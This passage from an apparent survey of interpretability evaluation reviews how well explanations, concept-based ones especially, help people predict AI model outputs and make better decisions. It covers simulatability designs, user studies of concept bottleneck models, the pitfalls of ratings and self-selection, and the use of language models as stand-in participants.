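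For any explanation based on internal features, the auditor also needs to know how much of the model's behaviour the features account for. One way to measure this is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and see how much worse the model predicts the next word. Suppose the model's average loss is 3.0 with its own activations, 3.3 with the reconstructed ones and 10 with the activations set to zero. The features then recover (10 − 3.3)/(10 − 3.0), or about 96%, of the difference. This percentage is high because the model performs so badly with its activations set to zero. The rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.3 still increases perplexity by 35%, which is a clear loss of quality. An attribution graph, which traces how features in earlier layers activate features in later ones and finally the output, can lose information at every layer it covers. The auditor should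 therefore ask for the loss itself as well as the percentage, both measured on the kind of text that the explanation is about.

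## Measuring whether people can predict the model

An explanation can pass every test in the previous section without helping readers understand the model. Researchers usually check whether it helps by measuring simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's outputs on new inputs after studying the explanations. People can predict a model's outputs without fully understanding it, but it is hard to predict them well by chance, and each prediction is either right or wrong.

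### Choosing the question

The question participants answer should match how people will later use the explanation. In *forward simulation*, participants see a new photograph and predict which species the model will choose. This suits users who need to know when to expect mistakes. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see a photograph and the model's answer, then predict the model's answer after a specific change, such as removing the stripes from the chest. This suits people who want to correct or contest a decision. In *bias discovery*, they say which properties the model relies on, such as the reeds in the background. Auditors usually want to know this.

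The best type of explanation may depend on the question people are trying to answer. In user studies for *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), the most faithful explanations were best for spotting features that a model should not use. Explanations that changed little between similar inputs were best for counterfactual questions, and short ones were best for forward simulation under time pressure.

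Participants should also describe the model's rule in their own words, because people can predict correctly for the wrong reasons. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial time series. Some predicted its decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

### Making the explanation the only difference

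People can learn a lot about a model just from examples of its decisions. Someone who sees 20 photographs with the model's answers may notice that it labels every bird near reeds as species A. All participants should therefore see the same photographs and answers, but only some should also see explanations. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to the explanations what participants learned from the examples.

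Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to include this comparison in a simulation test. They tested the same people before and after showing them explanations, so a second look at the same examples could account for some of the improvement. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by placing each person in only one group. One group saw heatmaps that highlighted eye-catching parts of each image and had nothing to do with the model. These heatmaps made little difference, which suggests that the benefit of real explanations did not come from closer attention to the images.

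The explanation must not reveal the answer during the test. In the first striped-chest example, the table of contributions ends in a total of 1.1, and anyone who knows that a positive total means species A can "predict" the model's decision from that number. Colin and colleagues therefore showed explanations only during training. For a concept bottleneck model, the test can show the photograph alone, so that participants have to predict the concept scores as well as the decision, or it can include the scores, which limits the test to the step from concepts to decision.

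The test also needs cases that the model gets wrong, because people who know the subject can predict an accurate model's answers without knowing anything about the model. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used texts on which every method was 80% to 90% accurate, so a participant who classified every text correctly would have matched the model that often. Participants first classified the texts without explanations, which gives a baseline. But the explanations showed how much each concept contributed to each class, which may have revealed the model's prediction.

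Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that the model got half of them right. Another solution is to use material that nobody knows beforehand, such as Baer and colleagues' artificial time series.

### A scoring example

Suppose two groups study the same 20 past decisions of a model that classifies photographs of birds into two species, and one group also sees explanations. Both groups then predict the model's answers for 20 new photographs, half of which the model classified correctly.

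| | Matches when the model is right | Matches when the model is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past outputs only | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 60% |
| Past outputs and explanations | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 75% |
| A bird expert who always names the true species | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |

The explanations added 15 percentage points, all of them on photographs that the model got wrong. Colin and colleagues express the benefit as a ratio, which here is 75/60 = 1.25. A ratio of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

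Suppose the photographs were an ordinary sample in which the model was right 90% of the time. The group without explanations would score 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%, and the group with them would score 79%. The bird expert would score higher than both, at 90%, despite knowing nothing about the model. The auditor should therefore report the first two columns separately. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) similarly records how often participants chose the model's answer separately from how often they chose the true class.

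Participants need to know that the model will be wrong unusually often, or they may assume that it is usually right and predict accordingly. Hase and Bansal checked that their participants understood this before the test began.

The groups must also be large enough. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups of 50 has a standard error of 3 points, so a gain of 15 points would be convincing. With groups of 10, the standard error is almost 7 points.

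### Why ratings cannot replace the test

Many studies ask people how clear or convincing they find an explanation, which takes less work than testing whether they can predict the model. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), volunteers saw images with explanations and judged, among other things, whether a clear causal relationship connected the explanation to the prediction. They could not check what had caused the prediction, so their answers could measure only how plausible the explanations seemed. The methods had classified all the images correctly, so volunteers never saw an explanation of a wrong prediction.

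Higher ratings of explanations do not reliably go with better predictions of the model. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. Higher ratings may therefore go with modestly better predictions, or with no improvement. An explanation that combined four methods was among the highest rated but had no clear effect on how accurately participants predicted the system's answers.

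Baer and colleagues found that ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were completely correct. This makes ratings hard to use in practice, because an auditor who relies on them usually doesn't know whether the explanations are correct.

Clear explanations can also make people overconfident. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people to judge statements about what an explanation had shown and what it had left open. Participants best understood lists of feature importance and plots of the model's decision boundary, but they also over-interpreted these most often. Those who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. A ranked list of concepts may carry the same risk. A reader may assume that removing the top concept would change the decision, even if another concept could take its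 place.

People may also give good ratings to a model with an obvious fault. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), 59 participants rated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. It explained each decision by showing five images that it treated as similar. If all five shared the original image's background, the AI had apparently used the background, which was irrelevant to the danger. Participants generally did not mind this and sometimes preferred it.

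In *Keeping Parts Honest*, participants who saw explanations from the paper's own method rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale. Their ratings averaged 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones. This suggests that they had some sense of when they were right, but not that the explanations had helped them.

### What the early prediction tests found

Hase and Bansal had 32 students predict the outputs of two models, collecting 2,166 predictions over 39 tests. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation, such as word or feature weights, short rules, or a similar case from the training data.

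Only two results were clearly positive. LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a linear formula, improved predictions about income by 11 percentage points. Explanations based on similar cases improved answers to counterfactual questions by 9.5 points. The paper reports 20 such comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance. Most estimates had a margin of error of around 10 points, so the other explanations may have had moderate benefits that the study was too small to detect.

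*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a two-phase version of this basic design to the explanations language models give of their own behavior, with both people and language models making the predictions.

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 1,150 participants and six methods that produce heatmaps. In each round, participants studied five examples and then predicted the model's answers for seven new images.

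| Task | Past outputs only | Best heatmap in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a model that used the background | 62.9% | 84.1% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 78.6% | 86.3% |
| Two species of fox that the model often confused | 58.8% | 62.6% |

Some heatmaps significantly improved predictions on the first two tasks, but none did on the foxes. Scores on a standard removal test of faithfulness poorly predicted which heatmaps would help. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where to look without showing which feature there matters. If the ear is highlighted, people still don't know whether its shape or its colour matters. Across the three tasks, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes.

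This is an argument for explanations that name a property, although the study did not test any. The heatmaps also differed in ways other than faithfulness, such as complexity, so the study does not show that faithfulness is unimportant. Baer and colleagues isolated the effect of faithfulness by varying how much of the highlighted area overlapped with the part of the time series that determined the decision. Participants predicted less accurately when the overlap was 70% or 55% than when it was 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and participants did no worse at 55% than at 70%. Small improvements in a faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to readers. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance.

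### When plain examples beat concepts

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) directly compared concept-based explanations with looking at the model's past outputs. The researchers invented two animals made of blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, colour and block shape were also related to the species. By changing one property at a time, the researchers confirmed that the model used the legs most, then colour, then block shape. Changing the background or posture sometimes altered the model's answer, but in no consistent direction.

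The analysis included 192 of the study's 240 participants. One group saw 50 images sorted by how confidently the model had assigned them to each species. Another saw images that gradually changed from one species to the other. The third saw concepts found by matrix factorisation, each shown as a row of example images with the relevant region highlighted. Participants then said whether each of five properties was relevant to the model.

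| | Sorted examples | Gradually changed images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All correct answers | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. For example, about four in five participants who saw the concepts thought the background mattered. Several said they had expected a relevant feature to be highlighted on its own, but the highlighted region often contained the whole animal. Such a region includes the legs, colour and shape, so it cannot show which of them the model used.

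This is strong evidence against one way of presenting concepts, but weaker evidence against concepts in general. The concepts had no names, and even the five that the researchers selected correlated only weakly with the model's output (0.21 to 0.34). A model that used a concept named "blue body" and showed its weight would avoid the problem of overlapping features. Sorted examples also had limits, because many participants saw blue animals of both species and concluded that colour could not matter, although colour matters if it makes one species more likely.

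### Named concepts and the limit of 32

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied named concepts. To explain a classifier that recognises 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields, they ran it on a *probe dataset*, a collection of images with concept labels. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from the labels.

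Changing the probe dataset changed the explanation of the same model. The main concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice-rink" with the ADE20k dataset, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. A method that names individual neurons gave very different names to 60 of 123 neurons depending on the dataset. TCAV's directions for the same concept had an average similarity of less than 0.1 across datasets, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. People who perfectly learned explanations from different datasets could therefore form different pictures of the model. An auditor should compare explanations from two probe datasets before testing either on people.

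Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier could learn each concept from a network's features. On a scale where 100% is perfect, the median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were supposed to explain. The explanation for "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". If a network's features barely distinguish images with screen doors from images without them, its decision probably does not depend on screen doors. However, a concept may also score low because its labels contain errors.

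The researchers recruited 125 participants to test how well people could use such explanations. Three groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in each image, and a fourth saw 10 example images for each class instead. All groups chose among four possible outputs, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
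| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of present concepts that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | |
| Model outputs predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Concepts had little or no advantage over examples. A difference of 4 points between groups of this size means little because individual scores had standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

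The accuracy for concepts also doesn't show whether people can follow a weighted sum, because the interface added up the class scores as participants marked the concepts, and the researchers counted the class with the highest total as the participant's prediction. Errors in prediction therefore came from errors in recognising concepts. The test also included only images for which the formula gave the same answer as the model when applied to the true concept labels, so unfaithful explanations could not reduce accuracy.

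Participants then chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, after seeing how accurately explanations of each length matched the model. Of the five options, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend at most 32. This limit reflects what participants preferred, and the study did not identify a length at which comprehension breaks down. Recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8, prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32, and nobody had to use a longer list. Still, the standard bird models use 112 concepts, far more than most of these participants wanted.

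### Recognising a concept is not predicting the model

Recent studies of discovered concepts often test whether people can match part of an image to a concept, which is easier than predicting the model's output. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduced HU-MCD, which uses an image segmentation model to find concepts with clear outlines. The study's 41 participants saw an image with one highlighted region and chose which of five groups of example images, each representing a concept, the region belonged to. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) used the same task with 58 participants to test a method that starts from concepts named by a language model. Both studies included two older methods: ACE, which groups similar image segments, and MCD, on which HU-MCD is based.

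| | HU-MCD study | ConEx study |
|---|---|---|
| The study's new method | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 34.3% |

The new methods clearly produced concepts that were easier to recognise. But the table doesn't show that ConEx is better than HU-MCD. ACE scored almost 16 points higher in the ConEx study than in the HU-MCD study, which suggests that the participants or images made the ConEx study easier.

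The HU-MCD study also found that concepts can be recognisable individually but hard to tell apart. Participants called 50% of MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 46% of ACE's, but matched fewer of MCD's regions correctly. According to Grobrügge and colleagues, MCD's concepts for the same class were too similar.

Neither matching task tests whether people understand the model. Participants can match a highlighted wheel to a row of other wheels without knowing what the model does when it detects one. Reversing every concept's effect on the decision would not change the correct matches. In Kumar and Ahuja's test with a linear surrogate, HU-MCD and MCD reproduced another classifier's top answer almost equally often, even though people found HU-MCD's concepts much easier to recognise. Easily recognised concepts therefore do not imply a much more faithful explanation.

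Larger studies of recognition have the same limit. *CFM* (2026) had more than 100 crowd workers for each of three tasks, which tested whether a concept's examples belonged together, whether people could name the concept, and how concepts related to one another. *Clarity* (2026) instead asked participants to judge from the displayed concepts whether the model's answer was correct. This is not the same as predicting the answer, and it does not show whether explanations help people make better decisions of their own.

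Recognition is still worth testing first, because people who overlooked concepts in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study reached the wrong output even though a computer did the arithmetic. A matching task could also test prediction by asking participants, after they identify the highlighted concept, whether the model's answer would change if that concept disappeared.

### Whether people find linear predictors easier

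There seems to be no published study in which people predict the outputs of both a linear and a nonlinear task predictor that use the same concepts. The common assumption that linear predictors are easier to understand therefore rests on indirect evidence.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) make the closest comparison in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained small neural networks to classify wines as high or low quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six attributes for each. The 340 participants saw the network's behaviour summarised as linear weights, as a decision tree, or as both. Weights helped more with the wines, whose attributes had roughly linear effects, and trees helped more with the mushrooms, whose attributes had nonlinear effects. Participants found trees harder to use from memory than with the tree in front of them, but did not have this problem with weights. Counterfactual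 questions were harder than forward simulation.

This suggests that the best form of explanation depends on how the concepts relate to the answer. But the weights and the trees both approximated the same nonlinear network, and the study used measured attributes rather than concept scores predicted from images.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined what makes logical rules hard to use. Participants read sets of rules about which food or medicine suited an imaginary alien, such as "if it is raining and the alien is grumpy, choose dairy or vegetables". They worked out the recommendation, checked one that the researchers supplied, or said whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect it. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually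 long.

Complexity mainly made people slower. Each newly defined concept, such as a new word for a combination of circumstances, added about 6 seconds. Each additional rule added about 1 second, and repeating the same conditions in several rules had no significant effect. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, possibly partly because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed and partly because the practice questions had removed people who struggled with the rules.

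People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a new concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out the combination each time. So breaking a decision into named steps may not make it easier to follow if the reader has to learn the names. The result may not apply to terms readers already know, such as "bone spur" for a radiologist.

Research on how people learn categories gives another reason to doubt that linear rules are always easier. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) describes a 1981 experiment by Medin and Schwanenflugel with two categories defined by four yes-or-no features. People had more trouble learning the category that a linear rule could separate than the one that needed a nonlinear rule. But they had to learn the categories from examples, as in Feldman's experiment.

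Researchers could test this directly by training a linear and a nonlinear predictor on the same six concepts and assigning each participant to one predictor. Some participants would see only concept scores and past outputs, while others would also see the linear weights or a table of the nonlinear rule. The new cases should include combinations of concepts on which the two predictors disagree, such as a bird with a striped chest and a white throat. The study should record time as well as accuracy, because a harder predictor may slow careful participants without making them less accurate.

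## Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions

Someone who can predict a model's answers does not necessarily make better decisions with its help. Suppose a model identifies birds correctly 80% of the time and a novice 60% of the time. A novice who copies every answer reaches 80% without understanding anything. Another novice may know how the model weighs stripes against throat colour, and so can predict its answers, but cannot tell whether they are right without knowing whether those features distinguish the species.

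*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) distinguishes between understanding the task, the model and the model's errors. It argues that explanations can teach people how a model behaves, but reveal its errors only to people who have some knowledge of their own. For example, if a model wrongly reports stripes on a bird's chest, a birdwatcher will notice the error only if they can recognise a plain chest.

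The explanations that do best when people predict a model's answers can also differ from those that do best when people make decisions with its help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated AI that judged whether meals in photographs were high in fat and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by listing the ingredients it had recognised (much like a list of concepts) or by showing similar meals. People who had to predict the AI's answers preferred and trusted the similar meals. People who judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, yet they noticed its errors more often when shown similar meals. One likely reason is that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answers but can ignore it when making their own decisions.

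### What a person has to add

For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy of a person working with a model is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*,

where *p* is the share of cases the model gets right, *a* is the person's accuracy on those cases, and *b* is the person's accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong. Someone who always copies the model has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so their accuracy is *p*. Doing better than that requires

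(1 − *p*)*b* > *p*(1 − *a*).

If the model is right 80% of the time, each percentage point of accuracy people lose on the cases it gets right must be offset by a gain of four points on the cases it gets wrong to keep their overall accuracy the same. If the model is right 95% of the time, the gain must be 19 points.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI support did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding explanations made no significant difference.

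To find out whether concepts help, a study needs at least four groups.

| Group | What participants receive | What a comparison with the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|
| No support | The case alone | |
| Label only | The model's answer as well | The effect of the advice |
| Label and concepts | The concepts it detected as well | The effect of seeing the concepts |
| Interactive concepts | The ability to change the concepts as well | The effect of intervening |

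Without the label-only group, researchers may credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the answer.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues, in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran this comparison in two studies. In one, 363 participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each person judged ten cases, eight of which the model had classified correctly, and never learned which of their answers were right.

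Both concept bottleneck models had a linear task predictor and six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Each concept appeared as a box, blue if the model had detected it and grey if it had not. The interactive group could click a box to switch it and see whether the model's answer changed.

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
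| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Interactive concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Always copying the model | 80% | 80% |

With emails, all three kinds of support significantly improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them. With birds, both concept groups did significantly better than the group without support, while the label-only group did not. However, neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, so the concepts may not have caused the improvement. The bird results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of several points from adding concepts.

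The clearest benefit was on emails that the model got wrong. Participants who saw the concepts but couldn't change them classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% in the label-only group. However, people without any support did about as well as those who saw concepts. The wrong label had apparently misled people, and seeing the concepts offset that effect.

This result is fragile because it was barely significant (p = 0.047), each participant saw only two such emails, and the emails came from a pool of six. The interactive group saw the same concepts but did not do significantly better than the label-only group on these emails. Showing the concepts made almost no difference on birds that the model got wrong.

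The value of catching errors also depends on how many the model makes. The overall accuracy of 83% implies that participants who saw the concepts were right on about 87% of the emails that the model got right. On the full set of test emails, the model's accuracy was 92.3%, not 80%. With the same values of *a* and *b*, joint accuracy would be about 86%, so people would be more accurate if they copied the model. Participants might exceed 86% on ordinary emails, because Bogani and colleagues deliberately included many difficult ones in the study.

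### People who used the interventions

About a third of the interactive group never changed a concept (31 of 87 people who worked with emails and 30 of 86 who worked with birds). When the researchers left these people out, the group's accuracy on birds rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). Leaving them out did not change the conclusions for emails.

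The 86% is weak evidence that interventions help, because participants chose whether to use them. The 30 people left out must have averaged about 77%, and some of them may have been less careful. The label-only group presumably included careless people too, but they had no boxes to ignore, so nobody could identify and remove them. The fair comparison keeps everyone in their assigned group, which gives 83% against 79% and no significant difference.

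Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion had no comparable effect in the email task. That reasoning holds only if effort matters equally in both tasks, and it may well matter more when people compare unfamiliar sparrows than when they read an email.

They attribute the improvement mainly to greater resistance to the model's errors. Leaving out people who did not use the interventions raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on birds that the model got wrong, and only from 89% to 91% on birds that it got right. But the model was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller rise added about 1.6 points to overall accuracy and the larger one only 1 point. People who used the interventions had a significant advantage over the label-only group only on birds that the model got right. These users may have gained more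 from accepting correct answers than from catching wrong ones.

Comparing individual decisions raises a similar problem. Participants classified 88% of birds correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. But they may have changed concepts mostly on photographs where the features were easy to see. With emails, they were correct 82% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 83% when they changed none.

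People used the interventions sensibly. They changed 33% of the bird concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Still, people left two thirds of the wrong bird concepts uncorrected, although the instructions asked them to adjust any feature they disagreed with. Errors were also less clearly defined in the emails. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% for the birds but only 74% for the emails.

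A better test would require a randomly chosen group of participants to review every box before answering, then compare that whole group with the whole label-only group.

### What the concept groups learned before they started

The instructions gave the concept groups another advantage. All participants in the bird study saw three example photographs of each species. The concept groups also received definitions of the six features, pictures showing where to look for them, and a statement of which species each feature indicated. They could use this material to identify the birds without paying attention to the model's explanations.

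*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. In its reanalysis of two earlier experiments, explanations improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive. They did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, where they offered hardly any new information. A field guide to sparrows gives most people new information, while a reminder that fraudulent emails create time pressure may not. To separate the effect of the field guide from that of the boxes, researchers would need another group that received the guide and the model's answers but no boxes.

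The boxes also described the model imperfectly. The task predictor used graded scores between −1 and 1, so two birds with the same blue and grey boxes could receive different answers, and participants were warned about this in the instructions. The concept encoder had learned one concept from CUB's labels for "brown crown", but participants saw it labelled "crested head", defined as a small tuft of feathers. Someone who saw no tuft and switched the box off was therefore changing the model's score for crown colour. A display that matched the model more closely might have helped people more.

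In the bird study, the researchers excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed, 130 were in the group without support. Those who remained in that group were probably unusually attentive, so the study may understate the benefit of support.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

Support did not affect how confident participants were about the emails. In the bird study, the interactive group was more confident than the group without support (median 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6), but not significantly more confident than the label-only group. Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the supported groups in either study.

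After leaving out people who never changed a concept, Bogani and colleagues found that the groups differed on one of eight questions about trust: the interactive group agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. Lower trust is not necessarily bad, because these participants had examined the model's concepts and seen some of its mistakes.

However, a model can get a concept wrong and still give the right answer. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people who could only look at the concepts tended to reject correct answers more often when the model had got more concepts wrong, while people who could change the concepts did not. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant on its own. Changing a concept may help because it lets people see that the answer would stay the same.

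More trust is useful only if people follow the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change the share of wrong advice that they corrected (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them).

Explanations can also raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose significantly after they saw the explanation. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of explanations based on typical examples, describes a similar result in a study where ten clinicians estimated the age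 of fetuses from ultrasound images. The model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations made them more confident but not significantly more accurate, and some did worse.

### Card players and skin specialists

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) also tested concept bottleneck models as advisers. In the larger of its studies, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played the card game blackjack. The model recognised concepts such as the total value of the player's cards and suggested a move. Some participants had a model that was right 98.9% of the time, and others had one that was right 81.3% of the time. The study measured players' accuracy by how often they chose the best move, not by how often they won.

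| | With the more accurate model | With the less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Label and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Interactive concepts, people who changed some | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Interactive concepts, people who changed none | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Seeing concepts improved accuracy in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but the usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. The interventions had no significant effect, and the bottom two rows have the same self-selection problem as the bird study. Each of the eight groups, two of which saw heatmaps, had only about 13 people. Everyone played the first game alone, and no group continued without support, so later improvement could have come from practice. Players with the more accurate model would have done much better by copying it, but some may have preferred their own strategy.

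In the second study, 12 participants with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions. All could change the concepts, and half also saw heatmaps. They were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model on the same images. The study had no group that worked without support and no group that saw only the label, so the participants may have done just as well alone. Those who saw heatmaps scored 81.7% and the others 75.0%, but with so few people the difference was not significant.

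Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often the specialists agreed with the model. On images where the specialists changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 82% on the other images. Since 66% is close to the model's accuracy of 70%, the researchers conclude that changing concepts helped people trust the model to the right degree. The similar percentages don't show this, because a specialist could agree with seven of ten diagnoses, including all three wrong ones, and be right only four times. The specialists may also have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

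Human interventions also affected the models differently from the simulated interventions in Koh and colleagues' experiments. They often made the concept scores more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's final answers, except with the less accurate blackjack model. One reason may be that people were experimenting. Of the 243 changes in the blackjack study, 160 set a concept to an intermediate value or were part of a series of changes to the same concept. A slider's final position may therefore reflect someone's curiosity rather than their belief. Researchers who want to measure corrections should ask people to confirm their final concept values.

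### Better decisions without a faithful explanation

A larger study of dermatologists found a clearer benefit. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also saw which visual characteristics the model had detected and where (p = 0.013). With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They always saw the images with the diagnosis alone first, then the same images with explanations at least two weeks later, so practice may have contributed to the gain.

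The model produced the diagnosis and the characteristics from separate output layers, so unlike in a concept bottleneck model, the diagnosis did not have to depend on the characteristics that the dermatologists saw. Those characteristics could still help by drawing attention to a part of the mole that deserved a second look, so better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

The amount of information may matter too. An earlier study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, showed dermatologists every characteristic the model detected, including uncertain ones. This significantly increased their confidence and trust, but not their accuracy. The later study showed only the explanation in which the model was most confident. It also used a more accurate model and gave the dermatologists fewer other tasks,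 so shorter explanations may not be the reason for its better result.

### What the studies leave untested

Feedback could change these results, because people who never find out whether they were right have little chance to learn when to trust a model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. With explanations but no feedback, people and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. With both, they tended to do better, although that estimate was uncertain. None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result. Hospitals could provide feedback during training, although birdwatchers often get none in practice.

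The bird and email studies also provide little evidence about more complex models, because both used a linear predictor with six concepts. Bogani and colleagues chose so few concepts partly because Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants had preferred shorter explanations. Furby and colleagues' studies used nonlinear predictors but did not compare them with linear ones, so it is unknown whether a nonlinear predictor would make concepts less useful for decisions.

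Bogani and colleagues also did not ask participants to predict what the model would do, so their results cannot show whether people who made better decisions understood the model better. The interactive design would make this easy to test. Before participants switch off a concept such as "striped chest", researchers could ask them whether the model's answer will change. The question might make people study the concepts more closely, so only a random half of the participants should see it while they make their decisions. The other half could answer the same questions at the end.

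## Using language models in place of human participants

A prediction test needs a new group of people for every kind of explanation, so comparing several methods on several models and datasets soon becomes too expensive. Even Hase and Bansal's study was too small to detect moderate benefits. Language models can read explanations and make predictions far more cheaply. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 24,560 combinations of method, model, dataset and prompt, with 20 predictions for each, for about $7.

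Another automated approach trains a network to replace human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains one with the same architecture as the explained model to predict that model's outputs from the inputs and explanations. The network also receives explanations for the test inputs, which may reveal the outputs it has to predict. A trained network may also extract information that no human reader could use, as ConceptSHAP's surrogate did with random concepts. A general-purpose language model given only a prompt is closer to a human participant.

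### How ConSim works

The explained models in ConSim classify short texts, for example by working out a person's occupation from a biography. A concept extraction method finds directions in the model's activations, and each direction is presented as the five words that activate it most. The language model that stands in for a person, called the simulator, then goes through three phases:

1. *Introduction.* The simulator receives a description of the task, the names of the classes, and a list of concepts with signs from "−−" to "++" for how strongly each counts against or towards a class.
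2. *Learning.* It sees 20 texts with the model's answers. Some versions of the prompt also show which concepts contributed to each answer.
3. *Test.* It predicts the model's answers for 20 new texts, without explanations.

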